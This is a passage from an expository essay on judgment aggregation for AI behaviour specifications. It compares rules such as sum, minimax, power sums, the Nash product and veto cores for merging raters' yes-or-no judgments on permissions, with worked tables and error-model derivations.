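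With the drastic distance, the sum rule still returns 1111 when nine raters oppose one, but its choice can be arbitrary on a long list of clauses. In the Game Theory Society's election, if any set of candidates could have won, this rule would have elected the candidates on the only two identical ballots, regardless of what the other 159 voters wanted. Slavkovik mentions it for its historical link to a well-known voting rule but finds it otherwise uninteresting. The drastic distance suits only a party for whom one wrong clause makes the whole document unacceptable, such as a regulator checking that it complies with the law.

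### Weights for important clauses

Hamming distance has the opposite fault of treating every clause alike. Slavkovik calls this highly arguable, since some issues have logical links to many others and some have none. A developer can instead give each clause a weight. If sₖ and jₖ are the specification's and the rater's answers on clause k, the weighted distance is

d(S, J) = w₁|s₁ − j₁| + w₂|s₂ − j₂| + … + wₘ|sₘ − jₘ|

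Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, distinguish external weights, which a policy-maker sets for everyone, from internal weights, which each voter chooses.

External weights can affect the sum rule's result only when links between clauses force it to overturn a majority. The rule then compares the majorities' margins, each multiplied by its clause's weight. Otherwise, siding with the majority on every clause is best whatever the weights.

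The minimax rule is more sensitive to weights. Suppose the developer gives drug harm-reduction advice a weight of 3 and the other three permissions a weight of 1 each. With nine raters against one, the tie narrows from six specifications to two, 0001 and 1110, each at distance 3 from every rater. The assistant may either give only drug advice or do everything on the list except give drug advice. By setting the weight at 3, the developer has decided that drug advice matters as much as the other three permissions combined.

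Internal weights let the rules account for how strongly raters feel about each clause. Suppose each rater divides 100 points among the four clauses. The tenth rater puts all 100 on drug advice, and the other nine each put 10 on drug advice and 30 on each of the other clauses. The specification 1110 is at distance 10 from each of the nine and 0 from the tenth, for a total of 90. The specification 1111 is at distance 0 from each of the nine and 100 from the tenth, for a total of 100. Both rules now return 1110, which seems better than anything they chose with equal weights. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) uses such weights to describe what each participant wants from the outcome. Slavkovik and Jamroga, in *Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation of Three-Valued Judgments with Weights*, construct weighted rules that also let raters abstain.

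Baharav and colleagues found a drawback of internal weights while studying whether the majority specification would itself win a vote. Suppose five raters judge three independent clauses as 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111. Three of the five accept each clause, so the sum rule returns 111. But the first three raters each disagree with 111 on two of the three clauses, so they would vote for its opposite, 000, and win, a result known as Anscombe's paradox.

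With external weights, some specification always at least ties with its opposite in such a vote and agrees with the majority specification on more than half of the total weight. With internal weights, every specification that at least ties with its opposite can be arbitrarily far from the majority specification, even if the panel uses only two different sets of weights. The paradox can't occur if the weighted average of the majorities across clauses is at least three quarters. In the five-rater example, that average is only 60%.

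A third possibility is to let whoever writes a clause set its weight. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, do this with the criteria a language model uses to score answers. The model takes on five roles, including user, domain expert and educator, and in each role writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria, with weights from 1 for polish to 3 for a core need. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Fu and colleagues argue that the role that writes a criterion is best placed to judge its importance. Their argument is less convincing for stakeholders, who have an interest in overrating the clauses they propose.

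### Writing one clause as two

A drafter can double a clause's weight by writing it twice in different words. Slavkovik and Ågotnes (2014), in *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets*, imagine two members of a hiring committee who disagree about whether a candidate is good for a position. If the committee also asks whether the candidate is not bad for it, the Hamming distance between the two members' judgments rises from 1 to 2, although they disagree no more than before.

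Suppose one bloc accepts three independent clauses and an opposed bloc rejects all three. The minimax rule returns the six specifications that accept one or two clauses, since each is at distance 1 from one bloc and 2 from the other. If the drafter writes the first clause as two equivalent ones, the blocs are at distance 4 and only two specifications are halfway between them. One accepts both versions of the first clause and rejects the other two clauses, and the other does the reverse. The bloc that wins the first clause must therefore lose both of the others, whereas before it could also have won one of them. If the two new clauses were independent, there would again be six results, each accepting two of the four clauses.

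The sum rule ignores the extra clause here, because it has the same majority as the original. In the nurse's case, where links exclude the majority specification, the wording matters to both rules:

| What the drafter does | Sum rule | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writes p, q and r once each | 111, 100, 010 | 111, 100, 010 |
| Writes r twice | 100, 010 | 111, 100, 010 |
| Writes p and q twice each | 111 | 111 |
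| Leaves r out | 111 | 111 |

Writing r twice raises the sum rule's totals to 6 for 111, 5 for 100 and 010, and 6 for 000. This eliminates 111, the specification that would have let the nurse get the dosage. The leximax-distance rule also eliminates 111, because its distances are now 3, 3, 0, compared with 3, 2, 0 for 100 and 010. A drafter gets the opposite result by going into detail about professions and dosages in general, or by leaving out r, because r then follows from p and q.

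Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes a central bank whose chair reverses the board's judgment by changing the questions it votes on. Most of the board believe that prices won't rise. The chair removes that question and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. Different majorities say yes to each, which commits the board to expecting prices to rise.

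Dietrich calls two lists of clauses equivalent if complete answers to either settle exactly the same questions, as in the nurse's case with and without r. Suppose there is more than one issue and a rule always returns a single feasible result. He proves that if no change of list can reverse any of the rule's conclusions, stated or implied, the rule must either follow one fixed person or ignore the raters. A developer therefore can't remove the problem by finding a better rule, but it can run its chosen rule on several equivalent lists and see whether the result changes.

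Exact duplicates are easier to handle. Slavkovik and Ågotnes suggest dividing a clause's weight equally among its copies, so that writing r twice gives each copy a weight of ½ and restores the original tie. They also want the distance to ignore answers that follow from other answers. One such measure takes the answers on which two specifications differ, counts the fewest on each side that imply the rest, and adds the two counts. For 111 and 100, accepting r implies accepting q, and rejecting q implies rejecting r, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. For 100 and 010, neither p nor q follows from the other, so the distance is 2 + 2 = 4. Both rules then return only 111, because it is at distance 2 from each of the other two raters' answers. The geodesic distance in Duddy and Piggins's *A measure of distance between judgment sets* (2012) gives the same result.

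The disadvantage is that with this measure, as with the geodesic distance, the sum rule no longer preserves majorities. Slavkovik and Ågotnes conjecture that this is true of every measure that takes logical links into account. But dividing weights among exact copies still preserves majorities, because every clause keeps a positive weight and following every majority still gives the lowest total.

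Clauses that are similar but not identical are harder to handle. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud (2025) proposes that similar items share some of their weight, so that nobody gains by adding near-copies. He intends this for benchmark tasks and for the questions on websites that match voters with parties. Fu and colleagues delete only exact duplicates. They keep similar criteria because several roles may have written them independently, which suggests that the criteria matter.

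One of their examples is a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. They show nine criteria for it. One gives credit for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad. Together these two carry 6 of the 25 points, or 24%. Merged into a single criterion, they would carry 3 of 22, or about 14%. The extra weight is reasonable if two people thought of the same point separately. If one person wrote the whole list, the repetition shows only that they went into more detail on that subject.

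### Numerical limits and graded answers

Some clauses need a number, such as the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers. Suppose five raters would accept at most 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10 harmful answers per million, and the distance between two limits is the difference between them. The sum rule returns the median and the minimax rule returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers:

| | Limit | Total distance | Worst distance |
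|---|---|---|---|
| Median (sum rule) | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 3.2 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Midpoint (minimax rule) | 5.5 | 20.5 | 4.5 |

Raising the limit slightly above 2 would move it closer to one rater's answer and further from the other four. Lowering it slightly would move it closer to two answers and further from three. If the last rater had answered 100, the median would still be 2, but the midpoint would be 50.5.

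Dietrich and List point out that, with an odd number of raters, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. Four of the five raters consider 5.5 too high, which is a serious objection to a safety limit. A developer who wants fewer such objections than the median would bring can choose a lower answer, such as the second-lowest, which is 1 here.

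The midpoint also depends on the scale. People often express risks in powers of ten, and on a logarithmic scale the midpoint between 1 and 10 is √10, or about 3.2, rather than 5.5. The median is 2 on both scales. Dietrich and List make the same criticism of averages, which mean little if the scale is arbitrary.

The original yes-or-no method can also handle graded answers. Suppose the assistant may never swear, may swear only in quotations, may also swear on request, or may swear by default. The drafter can write these four grades as three clauses, each of which presupposes the one before, so that the possible judgments are 000, 100, 110 and 111. The Hamming distance between two judgments is then the number of steps between their grades. The sum rule returns the median grade, and the minimax rule returns the grade halfway between the extremes, or the two nearest grades if the halfway point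 falls between them. If the drafter divides the permissive end into finer grades, the halfway point moves towards that end, but the middle rater stays the same.

Other clauses set a range, such as how blunt the assistant may be on a scale from 0 to 10. If three raters would permit 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 4 to 9, taking the median of each endpoint gives 3 to 6. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) calls this median rule perhaps the most democratic, since majorities determine both boundaries. It also reports Miller's proof that this is the least permissive rule that satisfies a set of basic conditions, including treating all raters alike and preserving complete agreement.

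### Clauses fixed in advance

A developer may not want to ask the raters about every clause. The law may settle some, and the company may have decided others, such as a rule against helping anyone make a bomb. Lang and colleagues represent such decisions by an integrity constraint, a condition that is set independently of the raters and that every feasible specification must meet. In their model every rater's judgment also meets the constraint, so they don't have to consider raters who reject a fixed clause.

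Suppose the developer decides in advance that the assistant may give drug harm-reduction advice, and nine raters judge 1111 while the tenth judges 0000. The developer can count the tenth rater's loss on the fixed clause, leave that clause out of the distances, or exclude the rater for giving an infeasible judgment. The leximax-distance rule gives a different answer each time:

| Treatment of the tenth rater | Other permissions granted | Clauses the tenth rater loses |
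|---|---|---|
| Count the fixed clause | One of three | 2 |
| Leave the fixed clause out | Two of three | 3 |
| Exclude the rater | All three | 4 |

Counting the clause compensates the tenth rater with a larger say over other clauses. Belief merging works this way. The co-owner who wanted a tennis court and a car park without a rent rise still had that wish counted, even though it was impossible. Compensation seems fair when the developer has imposed a contested choice about drug advice, but it seems wrong for the rule about bombs, since someone who would permit help with bombs has no claim to a larger say over profanity.

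The sum rule returns 1111 in all three cases. A fixed clause adds the same amount to every feasible specification's total, so counting it doesn't affect the comparison. Excluding people can still change the result, because it also removes their views on the other clauses. For example, if a regulator forbids the assistant to give the nurse the dosage, r is fixed at 0 and rater A's judgment of 111 becomes infeasible. If the developer keeps rater A, both rules return 100 and 010. If it excludes rater A, the sum rule returns 000 as well, and the minimax rule returns only 000, under which the assistant neither believes users about their professions nor gives dosages to professionals.

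Fixing a clause against the majority increases distance more under the sum rule. If the developer prohibits drug advice instead, the sum rule returns 1110 and the total distance rises from 4 to 12. The smallest worst distance stays at 2, because three of the six specifications that the minimax rule returned already prohibited drug advice.

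## What rules lie between the two?

With nine raters against one, the sum rule gives the tenth rater none of the four clauses, and the minimax rule gives them two. A specification that rejects only one clause, such as 1110, would be a milder concession, leaving the nine at distance 1 and the tenth at distance 3. Neither rule returns such a specification here, but several rules that combine their criteria do.

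### Raising distances to a power

The developer can make large losses count for more by raising each rater's distance to a power p before adding:

Dₚ(S) = H(S, J₁)ᵖ + H(S, J₂)ᵖ + … + H(S, Jₙ)ᵖ

The rule returns every feasible specification for which this sum is as small as possible. At p = 1 it is the sum rule. As p grows, the largest distances dominate the sum, and once p is large enough the rule gives the same result as the leximax-distance rule. For the ten raters, the sums are:

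| Clauses rejected | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 | p = 5 | p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 252 | 738 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |

The nine give up nothing at p = 1 or 2, one clause at p = 3, 4 or 5, and two clauses at p = 6 and above.

These thresholds depend on the length of the list and the size of the groups. Suppose two blocs disagree on all of m independent clauses, and the majority has r raters for each one in the minority. For p above 1, the sum is smallest when a slightly larger concession would cost the majority exactly as much as it saved the minority. If the majority gives up x clauses, this happens where r × x^(p−1) = (m − x)^(p−1), or

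x = m / (1 + r^(1/(p−1)))

rounded up or down to a whole number. With nine raters against one, x is a tenth of the clauses at p = 2 and a quarter at p = 3. A tenth of four clauses is 0.4, which rounds down to nothing, but on a list of 40 clauses the tenth rater would get four.

So at p = 2 the minority's share of the clauses matches its share of the panel, apart from rounding. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for AI systems that rank things, such as candidates for a donated kidney. They represent each person's preferences as a list of weights, as in the self-driving-car study, where averaging the lists left a minority with almost nothing. Instead of averaging, they use the angular mean, which is the list with the smallest sum of squared angles to everyone's lists. If 70% of people hold one list and 30% hold its opposite, 180° away,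 the angular mean is 54° from the majority's list. The majority then agrees with about 70% of the system's comparisons and the minority with about 30%.

Baharav and colleagues show that the angular mean gives each group at least its proportional share in the long run if the features of the items are equally likely to point in any direction. They also tested it on three real datasets, where people's preferences were so similar that the ordinary average already gave every group its share. The angular mean did clearly better only after they selected data with more disagreement.

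Squaring violates majority preservation. With six raters against four, the sums for rejecting none, one or two of the four clauses are 64, 42 and 40, so the rule rejects two clauses that six raters accept. Squaring also does little for isolated dissenters, since one rater against 999 doesn't get their way on any of the four clauses until p reaches 6. However, any power above 1 satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, because the sum falls when a loss moves from a worse-off rater to a better-off one without reversing their positions. Power sums also satisfy reinforcement, because the sum for two panels together equals the total of their separate sums.

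### What changing the power did to survey results

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, merged the values of European countries into a single set using powers. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extended the method and added a Dutch survey. They call the power p an "ethical principle", ranging from utilitarian at p = 1 to egalitarian at p = ∞, and let the decision-maker choose it.

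The European data cover 34 countries and two values, religiosity and permissiveness. Each country's score for religiosity is the share of its citizens who consider religion important, so religiosity comes first when the score is above 0.5. With countries weighted by population, the merged scores were:

| p | Religiosity | Value that comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | Permissiveness |
| 2 | 0.495 | Permissiveness |
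| 3 | 0.521 | Religiosity |
| ∞ | 0.580 | Religiosity |

Moving from p = 2 to p = 3 reversed the order, even though the countries' answers stayed the same. At p = ∞ the score is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, and the countries' populations no longer affect it.

In the Dutch survey, 795 residents of one municipality gave their views on energy policy, and researchers used the answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the preservation of nature and landscape tied for first. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At p = ∞, all five values tied in third place, so the municipality could not use that ranking to choose among them.

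The same power can also have different effects on different data. Results became practically indistinguishable from the egalitarian extreme once p passed 6 or 7 in the European data, but only at 13 to 15 in the Dutch data. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot the results for many powers before choosing one, which seems sensible for a behaviour specification too.

But their formula would not work on a list of clauses, because it raises the gap on each answer to the power p, instead of each person's total distance. For a yes-or-no clause the gap is 0 or 1, which raising to a power leaves unchanged. With nine raters against one, every finite p would return 1111. A developer who wants to share out the losses has to add up each rater's losses before applying the power.

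### Mixing the average with the worst

Another compromise gives the worst distance a weight w between 0 and 1 and the average distance the remaining weight:

(1 − w) × average distance + w × worst distance

For the ten raters, rejecting a clause raises the average distance by 0.8 and lowers the worst distance by 1. This is worthwhile if w > 0.8 × (1 − w), or w > 4/9. Rejecting a second clause has the same effect, so the nine give up nothing when w is below 4/9 and two clauses when it is above. At exactly 4/9, all eleven specifications that reject at most two clauses tie, so rejecting just one clause is never the only best option.

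If a minority share q of the panel disagrees with everyone else on every clause, the threshold is w = (1 − 2q) / (2 − 2q). This is 1/6 for a minority of 40% and almost 1/2 for one rater in a thousand. A weight of 0.3 would suit a developer who wants to share the losses with 40 raters out of 100 but not with one. Its abrupt cutoff would be hard to defend, though, because a minority of 28 out of 100 gets nothing and one of 29 gets half the clauses. With a weight above 1/2, a single dissenter gets half the clauses on a panel of any size.

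The developer also has to specify that the rule uses the average distance. Mixing the worst distance with the total distance instead would raise the threshold for the ten raters from 4/9 to 8/9.

### Capping the loss

A developer can also set a limit on the worst distance and choose the specification with the smallest total among those that respect it. For the ten raters, a limit of 3 excludes 1111, and the best choices are then the four specifications that reject one clause, each with a total distance of 12. A limit of 4 gives the sum rule's result, and a limit of 2 gives the same six specifications as the minimax rule.

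Capping each person's distance is probably the easiest compromise to explain to a panel, because the developer can promise that nobody will lose more than three clauses out of four. But the cap ignores how many people must lose clauses to keep that promise. With one dissenter against 999, each of the 999 would still lose a clause. The cap also can't be lower than the smallest possible worst distance, so the developer should compute that distance before announcing a cap.

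Raters can also set their own caps. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) ask each participant how far an agreement may depart from their own values. Participants whose views are close enough form connections and gradually move towards one another, dropping any connection that would take them past their limit. This produces several agreements, each shared by a group. On the same Dutch and European data that Lera-Leri and colleagues used, participants were much better satisfied than under a single agreement, as expected, since several agreements can fit a divided population more closely than one can.

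If each of the ten raters will accept losing only one clause, the nine can agree on 1111 and the tenth remains alone with 0000. A developer could accommodate both with defaults that users can change, such as the one for profanity, but not with a hard rule that applies to everyone.

### Multiplying satisfaction

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, uses satisfaction instead of distance. Suppose a rater's satisfaction is the number of clauses on which they agree with the specification. The rule multiplies all the raters' satisfactions and chooses the specification with the largest product:

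| Clauses rejected | Satisfaction of each of the nine | Satisfaction of the tenth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4⁹ × 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3⁹ × 1 = 19,683 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2⁹ × 2 = 1,024 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1⁹ × 3 = 3 |

The nine give up one clause. A satisfaction of 0 makes the whole product 0, so the rule never leaves anyone at 0 if some option gives everyone more than that. If no option does, the product may be useless. For example, if the developer offers the four permissions only as a package, 1111 and 0000 both have a product of 0 and tie, even though the vote is nine to one.

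The result also depends on each rater's starting level of satisfaction. If the developer adds a fifth clause, a ban on helping anyone make a bomb, and all ten raters accept it, everyone's satisfaction rises by 1. Granting all four permissions now gives a product of 5⁹ × 1 = 1,953,125, while rejecting one gives 4⁹ × 2 = 524,288. Adding a clause that everyone accepts therefore makes the tenth rater lose the concession on profanity or drug advice. The rules based on distance don't have this problem, since an independent clause that everyone accepts adds nothing to anyone's distance. A developer could leave unanimous clauses out of the count, but would have to decide this before seeing which choice favours whom.

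*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a family of formulas in which a parameter α sets the aversion to inequality. The formula becomes the sum of satisfactions at α = 0, the Nash product at α = 1 and the satisfaction of the worst-off party at α = ∞. For the original four clauses, the tenth rater gets one clause when α is 1, 2 or 3, and two when α is any whole number from 4 upwards.

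### Choosing the number

The rules differ more clearly when the size of the minority changes. If two opposed blocs judge four independent clauses, the majority gives up the following number of clauses:

| Rule | 999 against 1 | 9 against 1 | 6 against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power sum, p = 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Power sum, p = 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Power sum, p = 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted mix, w = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
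| Weighted mix, w = 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cap of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimax | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Mathematics can't determine which row is right, because choosing a setting means judging whose losses matter most. With power sums, sparing the tenth rater the loss of a fourth clause lowers the sum by 4ᵖ − 3ᵖ, and each rater who loses a first clause raises it by 1. At p = 2 the developer would therefore take a first clause from up to six people to spare someone their fourth loss, and is indifferent at seven. The point of indifference is 37 people at p = 3, 175 at p = 4 and 781 at p = 5. A developer might find it easier to ask stakeholders about these numbers of people than about p.

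A cap involves a similar judgment, namely that a loss beyond the limit matters more than any number of losses within it. Economists face the same choice when evaluating policies. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) proposes a formula that requires the planner to set a poverty threshold and decide how strongly to resist letting many people's gains outweigh a few people's losses. The paper does not give a firm answer about which class of such formulas to choose.

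### Which compromise people prefer

One source of evidence is what people themselves regard as a good compromise. Moore and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would lower the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
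|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum favours proposal two and the Nash product favours proposal three. Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life. The researchers showed participants bar charts whose area matched the sum, three-dimensional charts whose volume matched the product, both or neither. There were 102 participants in each condition. The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule when the two disagreed, and the share that matched both when they agreed:

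| Charts shown | Matched the product | Matched the sum | Matched both when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Guessing would match each rule 33% of the time. The preference for the product was strongest with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. The result without charts is less reliable, because participants who saw no charts often missed the proposal that both rules favoured. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest benefit, and to sums that subtract a penalty for inequality. In earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, people preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst off. Together, these findings suggest that many people want something between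 the two extremes.

They are weaker evidence about a panel split nine to one, because all three groups were the same size and nobody had to decide whether a small group deserved as much protection as a large one. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have made an even division look more attractive than asking which proposal the department should adopt. All the participants were adults in the United States. Moore and colleagues also kept every benefit at 1 or more. If a developer did the same for the ten raters by adding 1 to each satisfaction, the product would return 1111.

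The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 often chose another. In scenarios like the one above, it picked the shared favourite more often than chance only if the prompt described how to compute the product. It did better when the benefits were random numbers between 1 and 101. Claude 3 performed similarly, and less capable models were closer to guessing. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the results are weak evidence of whether a current model could be trusted to find a compromise.

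The choice between the sum and the product may also matter less often than these scenarios imply. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data and got different results on 89 of 12,600 self-driving-car dilemmas and 3 of 291 cases from the NLPositionality dataset.

### Letting minorities block options

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to at all, leaving the final choice among those for later. Voters say how much they like each option and which ones they find acceptable. Society should withhold consent from an option if too few voters accept it, if it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or if a decisively better option exists.

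Their Disapproval Veto Core protects minorities by giving each group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. A group with 10% of the voters must prefer more than 90% of all the options, while a group with 40% must prefer more than 60%.

Their Approval-Weighted Veto Core gives larger minorities more power. It calculates an opposing group's power by dividing the group's size by the number of voters who accept the option, instead of by the total number of voters. If 25 of 100 voters oppose an option that the other 75 accept, their power is 25/75, or 33%, instead of 25%. For a very small group, the difference is negligible. If more voters oppose an option than accept it, the ratio exceeds 1 and the opponents can block the option however they rank the others. So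 at least half the voters accept any option that survives.

The four permissions show how this works. Treat the sixteen specifications as the options, and suppose that each rater accepts any specification that costs them no more than two clauses. With nine raters against one, the tenth rater prefers every other specification to 1111. That is 15 out of 16, or 94%, so the tenth rater can block 1111. They prefer only 11 of the 16 specifications to 1110, or 69%, so they can't block it. For different splits of 100 raters, these numbers of permissions survive:

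| Split | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 99 against 1 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 90 against 10 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 75 against 25 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 60 against 40 | 2 | 2 |

The minimax rule grants two permissions in every row. Under the veto cores, one rater in 100 can't block anything the majority wants, but 40 can insist on an equal division. A developer could apply the sum rule to the specifications that remain after the vetoes. With the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, the majority would then give up zero, one, two and two clauses in the four rows, respectively, which is more reasonable than the result of either original rule.

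The principle about decisively better options would undo this. It excludes any option that even one voter finds unacceptable if everyone accepts some other option. Here everyone accepts the specifications with two permissions, so only those would remain in all four rows, including 99 against 1. The principle therefore gives a lone dissenter the same power as the minimax rule does, so a developer who rejected that rule for this reason should reject the principle too.

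Dong and colleagues compared their rules on five datasets:

- 319 cases in which people judged AI responses to ethical prompts
- 600 artificial elections
- nine political election surveys
- 60 cases based on a survey about kidney allocation
- 60 cases based on self-driving-car dilemmas

In 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, requiring only majority support let through options that a minority should have been able to block. The Disapproval Veto Core prevented this, but it admitted options without majority support in 52 of the AI cases and in every political, kidney and self-driving-car case. In half of the political surveys, it admitted at least one option approved by 4% of voters or fewer. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both faults in every dataset. Its design guarantees this, so the simpler rules' failure rates on real preferences are more informative.

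Both veto cores require information about what each rater finds acceptable, which a list of 0s and 1s doesn't contain. This information can greatly change the result. Suppose the raters split 60 to 40 and each accepts the loss of only one clause. The Disapproval Veto Core then returns the six specifications with two permissions, none of which any rater accepts, and the Approval-Weighted Veto Core returns nothing. A developer that still has to publish a specification would then need another rule.

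Blocking power also depends on who draws up the list of options, because the rules measure it as a share of that list. If the developer offered the ten raters only 1111 and 1100, the tenth rater would prefer just half of the options to 1111 and could no longer block it.

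## What happens when raters are mistaken, careless or strategic?

The rules compared so far treat the raters' answers as their true judgments. The tenth rater, who rejected all four permissions, may really oppose them, but may instead have misread the form, ticked boxes at random or exaggerated to win a larger concession.

### Disagreement as error

Suppose one specification T is correct, and raters disagree only because they make mistakes. Each rater errs on each clause with the same probability e, which is below one half, and every error is independent of the others. A judgment that differs from T on h of the m clauses then has probability

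e^h × (1 − e)^(m − h)

Multiplying these probabilities for all n raters gives

(1 − e)^(nm) × (e / (1 − e))^D(T)

where D(T) is the total distance. Since e / (1 − e) is below 1, this product is largest when the total distance is smallest. The sum rule therefore returns the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the specification that would make the raters' actual answers most probable. If e is 10%, each extra unit of total distance makes a specification nine times less likely. With nine raters against one, 1111 has a total of 4 and 1100 a total of 20, so 1111 is 9¹⁶ times as likely, or nearly two million billion times.

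Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2020), in *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reach a similar result for sources that may leave several possibilities open. For each source, their proof uses only the possibility closest to the candidate, so the result seems to be an approximation in their own model. The argument above is exact for complete yes-or-no judgments.

The minimax rule gives the maximum-likelihood estimate under a different model. Suppose each rater's judgment is equally likely to be any string within R clauses of T, where R is unknown. If B strings lie within that radius, the profile has probability 1/Bⁿ when every judgment is within R of T, and 0 otherwise. The minimax rule selects the specification with the smallest radius that covers every judgment, which maximizes the likelihood because B grows with R. On four clauses, 11 strings lie within distance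 2 of any specification and all 16 within distance 4, so the profile is about (16/11)¹⁰ ≈ 42 times as likely under 1100 as under 1111.

It is hard to think of a panel that errs like this, because small errors would have to be no more common than the largest permitted ones. If 1100 were correct, all nine permissive raters would have made the same two mistakes. The chance that nine random draws from 11 strings would all match is about 1 in 214 million.

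Both derivations also assume that a mistaken rater can submit any string. If raters notice infeasible combinations and start again, the likelihood also depends on how many feasible mistakes lie close to T. In the nurse's case, an error rate of 20% makes 111 about 1.75 times as likely as 100 or 010. If 100 were correct, one would expect some raters to slip to 000, which is only one clause away, but nobody did. No feasible string is that close to 111. Because 111 is also the most likely string under the radius model, treating the disagreement as error would break the tie and give the nurse her dosage.

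Other rules have error models too. Suppose the probability of a judgment at distance d is proportional to 2^(−dᵖ). Multiplying over the raters gives a likelihood proportional to 2^(−Σdᵖ), so the best estimate is the result with the smallest Σdᵖ, which is what the power-sum rule returns. An error on four clauses is 1/16 as likely as no error at p = 1, and 1/65,536 as likely at p = 2. Everaere and colleagues extend this to the leximax-distance rule by making p very large. They consider such a justification valuable in a rule meant to find the truth. But almost every rule in this family has one, so having one doesn't help a developer choose between them without evidence of how raters err.

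### When a larger panel is more reliable

Dietrich and List prove that the accuracy of majority voting on each clause rises toward 100% as the panel grows, provided raters are independent, equally skilled and competent on every clause. Raters are competent on a clause if each is more likely to be right than wrong, whichever answer is correct. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Contradictions like the one in the nurse's case also become rarer, because the correct answers don't contradict each other.

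Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Shared influences are a bigger problem than unequal skill, since raters need only be competent on average. Raters may have talked to one another or relied on the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading. Their second theorem therefore requires only that raters tend to be competent, meaning that any level of skill above one half is at least as likely as the level equally far below it. Larger panels are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability usually approaches a ceiling.

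Suppose that for four out of five clauses the evidence is good and each rater is right 60% of the time. For the fifth, every rater has read the same misleading article and is right only 40% of the time. Overall, a single rater is right 56% of the time and the majority of a 101-rater panel is right about 79% of the time, but no panel can exceed 80%. On the fifth clause, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

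Simulations suggest that a moderately sized panel can be enough to identify the true state when errors are independent. Everaere and colleagues generated a true state for ten yes-or-no questions (1,024 possible states), then produced 1,000 noisy profiles for each setting. At the lower noise levels, about 30 sources were enough to identify the true state more than 90% of the time. The simulations tested each rule on the kind of noise that suits it, so these results are an upper limit on what a developer could expect.

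The minimax rule gets worse as the panel grows if raters make independent errors. With enough raters, somebody will submit each of the sixteen possible judgments on four clauses. Every specification then has a worst distance of 4, and the rule returns all sixteen. The leximax-distance rule does better because it breaks this tie by choosing the specification whose exact opposite has the fewest supporters. If each of 50,000 raters has a 10% chance of error on each clause, about 5 will submit the opposite of the correct specification, and about 45 will submit the opposite of any given specification that is wrong on a single clause. The rule will almost certainly choose the correct specification, but its choice depends on the few forms with the most errors.

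All this assumes, as Dietrich and List say, that each question has an objectively correct answer. The question of whether an assistant should swear on request probably doesn't have one, but an error model would count everyone in the minority as mistaken.

The pattern of dissent gives some evidence about which case a developer is in. In the ten-rater example, the tenth rater is the only dissenter on each of the four clauses. If the four dissents were independent slips, the chance that one person made them all would be 1 in 1,000. So the tenth rater has either a consistent view or a problem with the whole form. Asking the same rater again later would help to tell which, since a person with a consistent view should repeat it.

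### Careless raters and small samples

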